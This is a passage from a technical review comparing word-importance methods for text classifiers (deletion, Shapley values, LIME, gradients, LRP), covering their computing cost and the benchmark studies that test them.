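| LIME, equal weights, long text | about 0.40 | about 0.40 |
| LIME, default weights, long text | about 0.29 | about 0.29 |

### Deleting pairs and rescoring

Deleting both adjectives gives a score of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Since their separate scores add up to zero, the whole 0.80 comes from their overlap. But the number of pairs to test grows quickly with length, from 15 in a six-word text to 4,950 in a 100-word text. Deleting pairs also fails when there are three synonyms, as in "dull, boring and tedious", because the remaining one keeps the output at 0.90. Even when deleting a pair works, it gives one score for two words, with no rule for splitting it between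 them.

Hase and colleagues search for sets of words instead. Their best method starts from random sets and moves to a similar set whenever that improves the result. A search for the two words whose removal lowers the probability most would pick "dull" and "boring". Because the search returns a set, it doesn't give each word a score.

Rescoring removes the top word, keeps it out, and computes new deletion scores for the rest. In the example, all six words score zero at first. If the program removes "dull", "boring" scores 0.80 in the next round. If it removes "the", the next round is as uninformative as the first. Real outputs rarely tie exactly, but tiny differences could decide the order of removal. Rescoring also gives all the credit to the adjective that stayed longer, even though the classifier treats the two alike.

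Rescoring, which means recomputing importance scores after each round of masking, is more useful for testing a ranking than for producing one. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen et al., 2021) adds it to the retraining test. Without rescoring, a ranking may look bad because a word still in the text carries the same information as one that was masked.

### Shapley values over whole words

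According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), methods such as deletion, LIME and Shapley values differ mainly in how they remove features and how they turn the resulting outputs into scores. Marginalisation changes how a word is removed, while Shapley values and LIME address redundancy in the scoring, by testing each word with many different sets of other words present.

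A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a word's effect over every possible set of other words. For a text of n words, the formula, which *Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives in general form, is

φ(wⱼ) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with wⱼ) − f(S)]

where S runs over all sets of words that exclude wⱼ, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when only those words remain. Equivalently, imagine putting the words back into an empty text in random order and recording how much the output rises when each one arrives. "Dull" arrives before "boring" in half of the orders and raises the output by 0.80. In the other half it arrives second and adds nothing. Its average is 0.40, and so is that of "boring". With three synonyms, each would get about 0.27.

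The deletion score is the term of this sum in which S contains all the other words. Its weight is 1/n, or one sixth in this review. For "dull" that term is zero, and the positive terms come from sets without "boring". *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same comparison for two parts of a model with identical roles. Deletion gives both parts a score of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

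*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied this idea to single predictions, using random sampling because the number of sets grows exponentially. The best-known version is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

For word scores, the units in S should be whole words. In the earlier example with output x₁x₂y, treating the three pieces as separate units gives the two-piece word a score of ⅔ and the one-piece word ⅓, as integrated gradients did. Treating the words as units gives each word ½. The output depends equally on both words, so the two-piece word's higher score comes only from how the tokeniser split it.

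Exact Shapley values can also mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some classifiers, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one has a value of zero. The paper does not show how often Shapley values mislead for text classifiers.

### LIME

LIME scores words by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered versions of a text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard program:

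1. Pick a random number of distinct words, anywhere from one to all of them.
2. Choose that many words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
3. Run the classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat, 5,000 times by default, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present.

The linear model's coefficients are the word scores. Like deletion scores, they need no pooling rule. Deleting every occurrence of a word together also handles repeated words such as "boring".

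For a classifier that checks whether "dull" or "boring" is present, Mardaoui and Garreau's results imply a coefficient of about one half for each word if the text is long and all altered texts count equally. Multiplying by the 0.80 in the example gives 0.40, the same as the Shapley value. By default, however, LIME gives more weight to texts with few deletions. If "dull" is missing from one of these, "boring" is probably still there, so the coefficients shrink to about 0.37 and the scores to about 0.29.

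This weighting depends on a setting called the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the score for the word "came" was negative with a narrow bandwidth and positive with a wider one.

### Removing many words makes sentences stranger

LIME and Shapley values reduce the problem of redundant words but produce more unnatural sentences, since both remove about half of the words on average. In the re-test by Pham and colleagues, the texts that LIME creates lowered accuracy by 16.38 percentage points on SST, 25.74 on e-SNLI and 17.85 on MultiRC, several times the effect of deleting one token.

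Natural replacements should therefore help LIME more than they help deletion. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's texts and repeated the retraining test, in which lower accuracy is better. With 30% of the top tokens deleted, accuracy was 70.82% for this version and 77.45% for ordinary LIME. The filled-in version also did better at 10% and 20%, but it agreed slightly less with human highlights, with an F1 of 0.557 against 0.568.

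LIME accounts for redundant words, but this did not clearly make it better than plain deletion. LIME agreed more with human highlights on SST, with an F1 of 0.568 against 0.534 for deletion. But deletion did better after retraining with 30% of tokens deleted, scoring 67.89% against LIME's 77.45%, where lower is better. Masked training might narrow that gap, since LIME depends much more than deletion on how a classifier handles texts with many missing words.

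## What each method costs to run

Deletion runs the classifier once for every word, which is a common reason for using gradients instead. How much this matters depends on the length of the text, the size of the model and the hardware.

### Counting passes

For a text of n words, deletion takes n + 1 forward passes, one on the full text and one with each word deleted. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length. Integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass at every step along its path. LIME runs the classifier on 5,000 altered texts by default. Estimating Shapley values from 100 random word orders takes 100(n − 1) forward passes, plus one on the empty text and one on the full text.

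| Method | Passes for n words | 20 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| Deletion | n + 1 forward | 21 | 301 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 100 forward, 100 backward | 100 + 100 | 100 + 100 |
| LIME, default | 5,000 forward | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Shapley values, 100 orders | 100(n − 1) + 2 forward | 1,902 | 29,902 |

Deletion takes much less computation than integrated gradients on the 20-word text. On the 300-word text, it takes three times as many forward passes, but integrated gradients also needs 100 backward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass if the software computes gradients only for the inputs, and about twice as much if it also computes them for the weights, as in training. So 100 steps take about as much computation as 200 to 300 forward passes, and deletion starts to take more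 than integrated gradients somewhere between 200 and 300 words. With 50 steps, the number Enguehard used, the crossover is between 100 and 150 words.

BERT's length limit also caps the number of passes deletion needs. A text that fits has at most 510 words, so deletion never takes more than 511 passes, about a tenth of LIME's default. Sampling methods can use fewer altered texts, but they lose some accuracy. *LIPEx* (2023) reports a test that removes the features LIME ranked highest from online discussion group posts and checks whether BERT's label changes. Across five versions of the test, the label changed for 78% to 90% of posts when LIME used 5,000 altered texts, and for 73% to 88% when it used 1,000. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) reports competitive results from a related method with 500 samples, on texts that averaged 200 tokens, for which deletion would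 need about 200 passes each.

Gradient attribution loses some of its advantage when a user wants scores for many labels. Each forward pass returns probabilities for all labels, so the same n + 1 passes give deletion scores for every label. Gradient attribution needs a separate backward pass for each one.

### From passes to computation

With deletion, a longer text needs more passes, and each pass takes longer. Deletion runs the classifier once on the full text of n words and once on each of n copies with one word removed, so it processes n + n(n − 1) = n² words in total. That is 400 words for the 20-word text and 90,000 for the 300-word text, or 225 times as many for a text 15 times as long. Attention widens the gap further because its computation grows with the square of the text's length. In one set of results in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022),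 occlusion took about 12 times as many arithmetic operations as a gradient score on pairs of sentences, and about 120 times as many on film reviews.

The total computation is still modest for a single text and a small model. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) estimates that a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The smaller BERT has 110 million parameters, so 90,000 words take about 20 trillion operations if each word is one token. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second at reduced precision.

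Real programs are much slower than that. *LIPEx* reports that LIME takes an average of 113 seconds to explain one discussion-group post with BERT, or about 0.023 seconds per altered text. At that rate, 301 passes would take about 7 seconds. This is tolerable for debugging one review, but a million reviews would take 80 days on one machine. A model with 70 billion parameters needs over 600 times as much computation as BERT for the same text.

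### Waiting time and memory

Total computation and waiting time can differ widely. The passes in deletion don't depend on each other's results, so a program can process many together or spread them over several machines. With 64 texts per batch, the 301 passes fit into five batches. The steps of integrated gradients are also independent. Rescoring removes the top word and scores the rest again, so each round depends on the result of the previous one. Ranking all 300 words this way takes 45,151 passes in 300 successive rounds.

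Gradient attribution needs more memory per pass than deletion, so fewer passes fit in one batch. Deletion uses only forward passes, so software can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. Gradients also require a backward pass, which uses those results again, so the software has to keep them. The smaller BERT has twelve sets of attention weights in each of its twelve layers, which for a text of 512 positions makes 12 × 12 × 512 × 512 numbers, or about 150 megabytes at four bytes each. A batch with all 100 steps of integrated gradients would need 15 gigabytes for the attention weights alone, though some software saves memory by recomputing them. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* found that plain and integrated gradients were the fastest methods on a six-layer BERT but needed a lot of memory.

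### Access to the model

Deletion works through any interface that accepts text and returns probabilities. Gradients require the model's weights and software that can differentiate through them. An auditor who can reach a company's classifier only over the internet can therefore compute deletion scores but not gradients. But the auditor may have to pay for each of the 301 requests, and the company may limit their number. If the interface returns only a label, a deletion score shows only whether the label changed, so most words will tie at zero.

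Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, reduce the number of queries needed to rank words. They use a separate attention model, trained on a different dataset, to score all the words in one pass without querying the target classifier. They then multiply these scores by others that use the target's output. The scores based on the target's output are important for explaining the target, since the attention scores describe the separate model.

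### A timing from robustness testing

Yoo and Qi timed both kinds of ranking as part of a robustness test. They ran TextFooler on 1,000 film reviews with a BERT classifier. The run took 17,268 seconds with deletion ranking and about half as long, 8,760 seconds, with gradient ranking.

Both totals include the steps that follow the ranking, so the ranking itself probably became more than twice as fast. The run with gradient ranking was 8,508 seconds shorter, or about 8.5 seconds per review. If the later steps took equally long in both runs, deletion ranking took at least 8,508 seconds. But the ranking affects which words the later steps work on, so their time may have changed too. Those steps were also slow. When Yoo and Qi kept the gradient ranking but used a smaller model in one of the later steps, the total fell to 5,988 seconds.

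### Reusing work in left-to-right models

In a left-to-right language model, the vector at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it. If we delete "unaffable" from "The host was unaffable", the vectors for the first three words stay the same in every layer. A program can store them during the run on the full text and reuse them. On average, it can reuse the vectors for about half of the text. For a 300-word text, the number of words the model processes falls from 90,000 to 300 + (299 + 298 + … + 0) = 45,150.

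Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times from this, compared with a theoretical 2 times. The scores are the same apart from small rounding errors.

This doesn't work for BERT. Its attention runs in both directions, so deleting "unaffable" changes the output of every layer at every position. Only the embeddings of the earlier words, and what the first layer computes from each of them separately, stay the same.

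### Scoring fewer words

The simplest way to reduce computation is to score only candidate words. Checking whether a name affected a decision takes two passes, one with the name and one without it. Scoring only the 40 adjectives in a long review takes 41. The scores are the same as in a full run, but the user has to choose the candidates well.

A program can also score whole phrases first by deleting each one, then score only the words in the highest-scoring phrases. If it divides a 300-word text into 30 phrases of ten words and keeps the top three, it needs 1 + 30 + 30 = 61 passes instead of 301.

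Liu and colleagues tested this idea with paragraphs and sentences instead of phrases and words. They had a 70-billion-parameter language model answer questions from several paragraphs. The score from deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Words in a phrase probably interact more than sentences in a paragraph do, so the correlation may be weaker for phrases and their words.

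The search can miss redundant words such as "dull" and "boring". If they are in different phrases, both phrases score zero and the program drops them. If they are in the same phrase, the program keeps it, but each word still scores zero. A phrase can also score near zero because one of its words supports the label and another opposes it.

Gradients can provide the shortlist instead. Ranking all 300 words by gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and deletion then scores the top 20. Both methods use the same forward pass on the full text, so the total is 21 forward passes and one backward pass. Deletion corrects the order within the shortlist, but it can't add a word that the gradient ranked too low, for example because of saturation.

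### How well backward passes predict deletion scores

This shortcut works only if the cheap ranking puts the right words near the top. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared several methods with deletion on BERT classifiers for film reviews. They hid one token at a time with the attention mask and measured the change in the logit. The average correlations with those deletion scores were:

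| Method | SST (short texts) | IMDB (long texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The last two methods, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the text. AttnLRP gives part of each share to the attention weights, so it must pass that part back through the softmax. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and skips this step. You et al. conclude that the softmax step is a major source of error, which fits the earlier account of saturated attention. The evidence is weaker on long texts, where CP-LRP was only 0.01 better than AttnLRP.

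They also found that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different scores for the same function, because it splits a product's score equally between its two factors. For example, if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 4, their product is 24. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). With either grouping, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so all three deletion scores are 24.

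The correlations suggest that integrated gradients is a poor way to make a shortlist, at least for these classifiers, but they cover all the tokens in a text, and a shortlist only has to include the few with the highest deletion scores. You et al. don't report how often a shortlist made with integrated gradients would include those tokens.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* combines the exact gradient with higher derivatives in random directions, which can improve the estimate of deletion scores. It proves that, if the derivatives shrink quickly enough at higher orders, the number of model evaluations needed to estimate every deletion score to within an error proportional to ε grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, regardless of the text's length. No method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

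Ignoring the constant factor, an ε of 0.01 means about 200 evaluations, whether the text has 300 tokens or 30,000. BERT's inputs are too short for this to help much, especially since each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass. The paper's experiment used 12 passages and a language model with one billion parameters. According to the paper, deleting each passage in turn may be faster at that size.

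### Using a smaller model

Deletion scores from a small model can approximate those from a large one. Liu and colleagues scored the same answers with Llama models of different sizes. Scores from the 70-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. To reduce the error, they used the small model's scores to choose a shortlist of passages, then rescored the shortlist with the large model. A shortlist of ten passages from the 8-billion-parameter model contained 85% of those with unusually high scores in the large model.

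Liu and colleagues combined shortcuts to make deletion over 300 times faster in some settings. Their results are for sentences and paragraphs, and all the models came from closely related families. A BERT user could try DistilBERT as the small model, but would first have to train it on the same labels, and it might rely on different words.

### Training a model to predict the scores

Another option is to run deletion once, on a training set, and train a small model to predict the scores. *AdapLeR* (Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar, 2022) took an early, related approach with gradient scores. It trained small predictors inside BERT to estimate the scores during the forward pass, because a backward pass would have been too slow. Discarding the tokens estimated to be unimportant made classification up to 22 times faster, though this figure doesn't measure the time saved in computing the scores.

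Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, predict deletion scores directly. They work with classifiers built from language models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide each training document into units such as sentences or table rows, delete each unit in turn, and record the fall in the probability of the chosen answer.
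2. Record how much attention the last positions of the prompt give to each unit in the original run.
3. Fit one weight per attention feature so that the weighted sum correlates as well as possible with the deletion scores.

For the largest of Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers, this takes only 640 weights. Computing the scores on new documents adds 2% to 7% to the time of an ordinary run, while deletion takes 33 to 36 times as long as the run and the scores together. The researchers processed one text at a time, so batching the deletions would reduce the difference in waiting time.

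The training set had 44,747 questions and 379,405 units, so computing its deletion scores took about 424,000 forward passes for each classifier. The test documents averaged about 37 units. At that length, the method must be used on about 11,500 documents before it saves as many passes as the training scores took. It makes up the computing time sooner, because the training documents were much shorter. It therefore suits a company that explains every decision, but not a researcher with a few hundred texts.

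It is less clear how closely the predictions match real deletion scores. Cheng and colleagues test them against passages that people marked, because they want to find the evidence that answers a question rather than whatever influenced the model. With the largest fine-tuned classifier, the predicted scores ranked a marked unit first for 90.3% of questions, compared with 78.4% for real deletion scores. In another test, they replaced the proposed answer in a question with a wrong number or the letter x. The predicted scores were still highest for the marked passages, but this was true of real deletion scores much less often. However, a model may be able to reject "x" without using the passage, in which case the low deletion score would be correct.

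The method would also need changes to score words. Its attention features are sums over all the tokens in a unit, which could favour words split into many pieces. It could still be trained on whole-word deletion scores, which would let the fitted weights correct for some of this bias.

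## Tests of which method ranks words better

A deletion score has a clearer definition than a pooled gradient, but it may not rank words better. Nobody has a list of the words a classifier relied on, so researchers have to test rankings indirectly, and the choice of test affects which method does better.

### Changing words in ranked order

Yoo and colleagues came closest to directly comparing whole-word deletion with pooled gradients. In their 2020 robustness test, a program replaced words in a text with near-synonyms in ranked order, and they recorded how often the classifier's label changed. They compared a ranking by deletion score, a random ranking, and a ranking by the norm of the loss gradient, averaged over each word's pieces.

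They used 1,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI (where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other) and 500 short film reviews from a dataset called MR. The synonyms came from three sources, which makes nine settings for BERT. They also tested an LSTM, which normally reads whole words, on Yelp and MR. The table gives the percentage of texts whose label changed:

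| Data | Synonyms | BERT, deletion | BERT, gradient | BERT, random | LSTM, deletion | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | GloVe | 33.7 | 33.2 | 29.9 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | HowNet | 91.9 | 77.6 | 72.3 | 95.2 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Yelp | WordNet | 54.3 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| MR | GloVe | 17.0 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.4 |
| MR | HowNet | 53.6 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 80.2 | 76.6 | 68.0 |
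| MR | WordNet | 54.0 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | GloVe | 18.5 | 18.8 | 18.3 | | | |
| SNLI | HowNet | 84.8 | 68.4 | 82.6 | | | |
| SNLI | WordNet | 46.7 | 46.9 | 46.2 | | | |

On BERT, deletion was clearly better in two settings, Yelp and SNLI with synonyms from HowNet, a database of word meanings. In the other seven, the two rankings were within three points of each other, and gradients were ahead in four.

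Yoo and colleagues also tried a form of deletion that replaces each word with the unknown token. This ranking did at least as well as gradients in 12 of the 15 settings. Erasing the word did so in only 9, although they write that both deletion rankings did so in 12.

The SNLI result is odd because random order (82.6%) also beat the gradient ranking (68.4%). With the other two synonym sources, the gradient ranking did about as well as deletion on the same sentence pairs, although neither ranking depends on the synonyms. The success rate must therefore depend partly on which words have usable replacements, not only on the ranking.

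It is also a blunt measure, because the program kept going down the list until the label changed or no words were left. Even a poor ranking reaches the important words eventually. The share of words the program had to change is more informative, since a good ranking reaches them early. For BERT on Yelp, the percentages were:

| Synonyms | Deletion, word erased | Deletion, unknown token | Gradient | Random |
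|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 6.85 | 6.48 | 6.16 | 8.18 |
| HowNet | 5.10 | 4.73 | 5.58 | 7.46 |
| WordNet | 9.38 | 9.02 | 9.10 | 11.16 |

All the rankings clearly beat random order here. The gradient ranking needed fewer changes than deletion in two of the three settings. In the HowNet setting, where deletion led by 14.3 points, the difference in words changed was only about half a percentage point. But these figures cover only reviews on which every method succeeded, so they leave out the reviews where the gradient ranking failed.

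If pooling subwords caused the gap between deletion and gradients, deletion's lead should be smaller on an LSTM that reads whole words, since it has one embedding per word and nothing to pool. With HowNet synonyms on Yelp, deletion led by 5.2 points on the LSTM and 14.3 on BERT. But on MR, deletion led by 3.6 points on the LSTM, while gradients led by 3.0 on BERT. There are no LSTM results for SNLI, where BERT's gap was largest. The two networks also differ in much more than how they split words, so these results don't show whether pooling caused the gap.

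Yoo and colleagues combined the gradients for a word's pieces only by averaging them, which can dilute a strong piece with weak ones. Using the sum or maximum instead might have ranked split words differently.

Deletion also needed more runs of the classifier. On Yelp with GloVe synonyms, it averaged 189 runs per successful text, compared with 55 for gradients and 61 for random order. Under a very tight limit on runs, gradients and random order did better than deletion, which uses one run per word before the program changes anything. Yoo and Qi's 2021 timings, described in the previous section, are consistent with this.

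### Planting words that decide the label

A cleaner test is to build a classifier whose important words are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by planting shortcuts, which are artificial tokens that determine the label. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Choose a rule, such as "a text that contains the token #0 is negative".
2. Copy some real training texts, insert the token at a random position in each, and set the labels by the rule. The copies make the training set 20% larger.
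3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first classifier should be almost perfect and the second no better than chance.
5. Score the tokens of those texts with each attribution method, and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

Step 4 makes the test convincing. The BERT classifiers trained on the original data got 50% of the shortcut texts right, so the rest of the text did not help predict the planted label. Those trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% right. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points, so they had still learned the real task.

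Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, a single token decides the label. In the second, that token decides the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, two tokens appear in every text and their order decides the label. The datasets were SST-2, the longer IMDB film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

The measure was precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted. It looks at the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. Each cell below gives the precision on BERT for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair:

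| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | .99 / .99 / 1.00 | .99 / .87 / .96 | .99 / .99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean (logit) | .41 / .44 / .42 | .41 / .38 / .41 | .41 / .45 / .44 |
| Gradient, mean (probability) | .43 / .45 / .42 | .39 / .34 / .41 | .44 / .46 / .44 |
| Gradient times input | .29 / .58 / .31 | .59 / .35 / .50 | .41 / .43 / .47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | .29 / .58 / .31 | .59 / .35 / .50 | .41 / .43 / .47 |
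| Integrated gradients, mask token (logit) | .71 / .58 / .71 | .99 / .62 / .61 | .69 / .50 / .47 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (probability, 1,000 steps) | .48 / .48 / .56 | .80 / .47 / .48 | .28 / .29 / .29 |
| Integrated gradients, padding (logit) | .79 / .27 / .14 | .28 / .47 / .27 | .36 / .46 / .18 |
| Integrated gradients, padding (probability) | .81 / .18 / .10 | .21 / .31 / .14 | .16 / .37 / .12 |
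| LIME, unknown token, 3,000 altered texts | .98 / .88 / .77 | .99 / .77 / .71 | 1.00 / .59 / .78 |

The norm of the gradient, one of the simplest scores in the table, found the planted tokens almost every time. The mean of the same gradients found them less than half the time, so the difference comes entirely from how the gradient's 768 numbers are reduced to one.

The mean's errors were also large. On the toxicity data with a single planted token, that token's average rank was 48 by the mean and 1 by the norm. The mean ranked the token first in 41% of texts, so it must often have ranked it very low in the others. We would expect this from a score that is large in magnitude for the right token but has an unreliable sign.

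Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave identical figures, and Bastings and colleagues conclude that extra steps along the path make no difference in this case. BERT's layer normalisation may be the reason. As described earlier, it makes these scores close to zero if the program uses the full sum of the input vectors. A straight path to zero changes only the size of those vectors, so every step would produce the same ranking. If so, the poor precision would come from the choice of vectors and might not apply to other versions of gradient times input.

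On the LSTM, the order was nearly reversed. Gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 on every dataset with a single planted token, while the norms fell to about 0.5 on the two-token rules. This difference between networks may explain the conflict in the second section, where gradient times input did best in Sushil and colleagues' LSTMs but the L2 norm did better in Zaman and Belinkov's multilingual models. Choosing a gradient score because it worked on a different kind of network is risky.

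Bastings and colleagues did not test deletion, and the closest method in their study is LIME, which removes many tokens at once. LIME was nearly perfect on single tokens but less precise on most of the two-token rules. Replacing tokens with a special token worked better on average than erasing them.

Deletion would probably do well on the two-token rules, because the rule no longer applies once either planted token is removed. It could do poorly on about half the texts, where the review itself would already support the planted label, because removing the token might barely change the output.

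Bastings and colleagues also did not test split words. They added each planted token to the vocabulary as a whole entry, so it was always a single piece and its score needed no pooling. Someone could run the same protocol with a rare word that BERT splits into three pieces, then compare deletion with the sum, mean and maximum of the piece scores. The published results support the gradient norm for scoring a piece, but not any rule for scoring a word. They also come from only one training run per classifier.

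### Removing words and tracking the output

The most common test needs no planted words and uses the deletion curve introduced earlier. The output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted first, and stay high for as long as possible when the lowest-scoring tokens are deleted first. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, advise checking both orders because a method can do well in one and badly in the other.

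As Pham and colleagues showed, a curve favours scores that use the same removal operator. It is therefore surprising that deletion did badly in the best-known comparison of this kind, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained BERT on sentence pairs (e-SNLI), long film reviews and tweets, using five random seeds for each. They then replaced 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens with the mask token, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the performance curve. Lower is better:

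| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Random | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

Occlusion, the form of deletion tested, was barely better than random order on sentence pairs, slightly better on tweets and much worse on film reviews. The L2 norms did far better on the two datasets of short texts. Gradient times input with the mean, which ranks tokens as the standard formula does, was no better than occlusion on those two datasets. That agrees with the planted-shortcut results.

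No method clearly beat random order on the film reviews, so these results are little help in deciding which method is best. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, more than BERT can process at once, and the test set had only 199 of them. The areas for the two L2 norms varied by about 9 points between seeds.

Subwords do not explain the gap between occlusion and gradients here. Atanasova and colleagues ran the same test on an LSTM and a convolutional network that both started from GloVe's whole-word vectors. On e-SNLI, gradients led occlusion by 18 points on BERT, 17 on the LSTM and 23 on the convolutional network.

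This may be partly because occlusion computed its scores by replacing each token with the value zero, while the curve replaced tokens with the mask token. The occlusion scores matched the words that people had highlighted much better than random scores did, so they were not just noise. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how highly those words ranked, occlusion got 0.54 on e-SNLI, random scores got 0.30 and the best gradient method got 0.62.

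Later results also make occlusion's low position look unusual. In Madsen and colleagues' 2024 masking test, deletion did much better than both random order and integrated gradients on SST-2. But their classifiers had seen masked texts in training, and the test did not include the gradient norms that did so well in 2020. Plain deletion also did much better in Pham and colleagues' results than Atanasova's would suggest. On balance, the 2020 study is good evidence for the L2 norm, but weaker evidence that deletion ranks words badly.

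### Deletion curves with layer-wise relevance propagation

You and colleagues (2025) tested deletion, integrated gradients and the two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) introduced in the previous section. In an ordinary layer, LRP divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is input i multiplied by its weight for unit j, and Rⱼ is the score that unit j has received. Suppose a unit adds up contributions of 3 and 1 and has a score of 8. The two inputs get 6 and 2. If the contributions are 5 and −1, they get 10 and −2. The total stays at 8 in both cases, so the scores that finally reach the tokens add up to the output, apart from a small correction that prevents division by zero.

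Attention is harder because it multiplies attention weights by vectors, and both depend on the text. You et al. argue that passing scores back through the attention softmax, as AttnLRP does, causes two kinds of error. It relies on a linear approximation, which can miss the effect of removing a token entirely. It can also spread scores over tokens that contribute nothing, because attention weights always add up to one, even when no token is relevant.

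They tested this by treating the attention weights as fixed in only some layers. On SST, treating them as fixed in the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation with deletion scores from 0.22 to 0.55. Treating them as fixed in every layer, which is CP-LRP, gave 0.52. Most of the error therefore seems to arise in the later layers, at least on these short reviews.

Their deletion curves tracked the logit of the predicted label. The table gives the result with the highest-scoring tokens removed first, where lower is better, and with the lowest-scoring removed first, where higher is better. The difference between the two should be large:

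| Method | SST, highest first | SST, lowest first | SST, difference | IMDB, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Deletion was far better than integrated gradients on both datasets, but it did not beat LRP. The three leading methods were close on SST. On IMDB, the difference for each form of LRP was more than twice that for deletion.

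On SST, deletion was the best method when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first, so it was good at identifying tokens the classifier could do without, but it was hardly better than integrated gradients when the highest-scoring tokens were removed first. Deletion finds the best single token to remove, but its scores don't measure the effect of removing other tokens once that one is gone. In the earlier example of a review that is "dull and boring", both adjectives score zero, so a test that removes tokens in order of those scores might remove "the" before either of them.

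AttnLRP's correlation with deletion on SST was only 0.22, yet it had a slightly larger difference on the curve. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.05 and also did poorly on the curve. A low correlation with deletion therefore shows only that a method measures something other than the effect of removing a single token, not that its ranking is bad.

The IMDB results may favor LRP because the test removed tokens in blocks. You et al. used blocks of 16 to save computation on these long reviews. Ranking the blocks requires combining the scores of their tokens. LRP scores are designed to add up, but deletion scores for single tokens don't add up to the effect of deleting the whole block. Combining the scores of a word's pieces raises the same problem, with fewer tokens.

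Like the planted-shortcut study, this one does not test whole words, because You and colleagues removed single pieces both to compute the deletion scores and to draw the SST curves. They also did not test the gradient norm. Their result for integrated gradients may not apply to versions that use a different baseline. In Bastings and colleagues' single-token test on IMDB, changing the baseline from the padding token to the mask token raised the method's precision from 0.28 to 0.99.

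Some newer methods use a deletion test to build their scores, which makes their results on deletion curves harder to interpret. Han and colleagues compare the internal vectors for a text with those for texts that the classifier confidently places in other classes, and each comparison produces a candidate set of scores. They then remove each candidate's top-ranked tokens one by one and keep only the candidates for which this lowers the probability by an unusually large amount. The final score is the average of the candidates they keep.

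On BERT, when the top-ranked tokens were removed first, the probability fell on average 1.30 times as much with this method as with the best competing method. But the competing methods had no such selection step, so part of the gain may come from choosing rankings with almost the same test later used to evaluate them. The comparison included attention, LRP and methods based on internal vectors, but not plain deletion, which would have been a natural competitor because the method already requires many deletion runs on each text.

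### Newer models and newer comparisons

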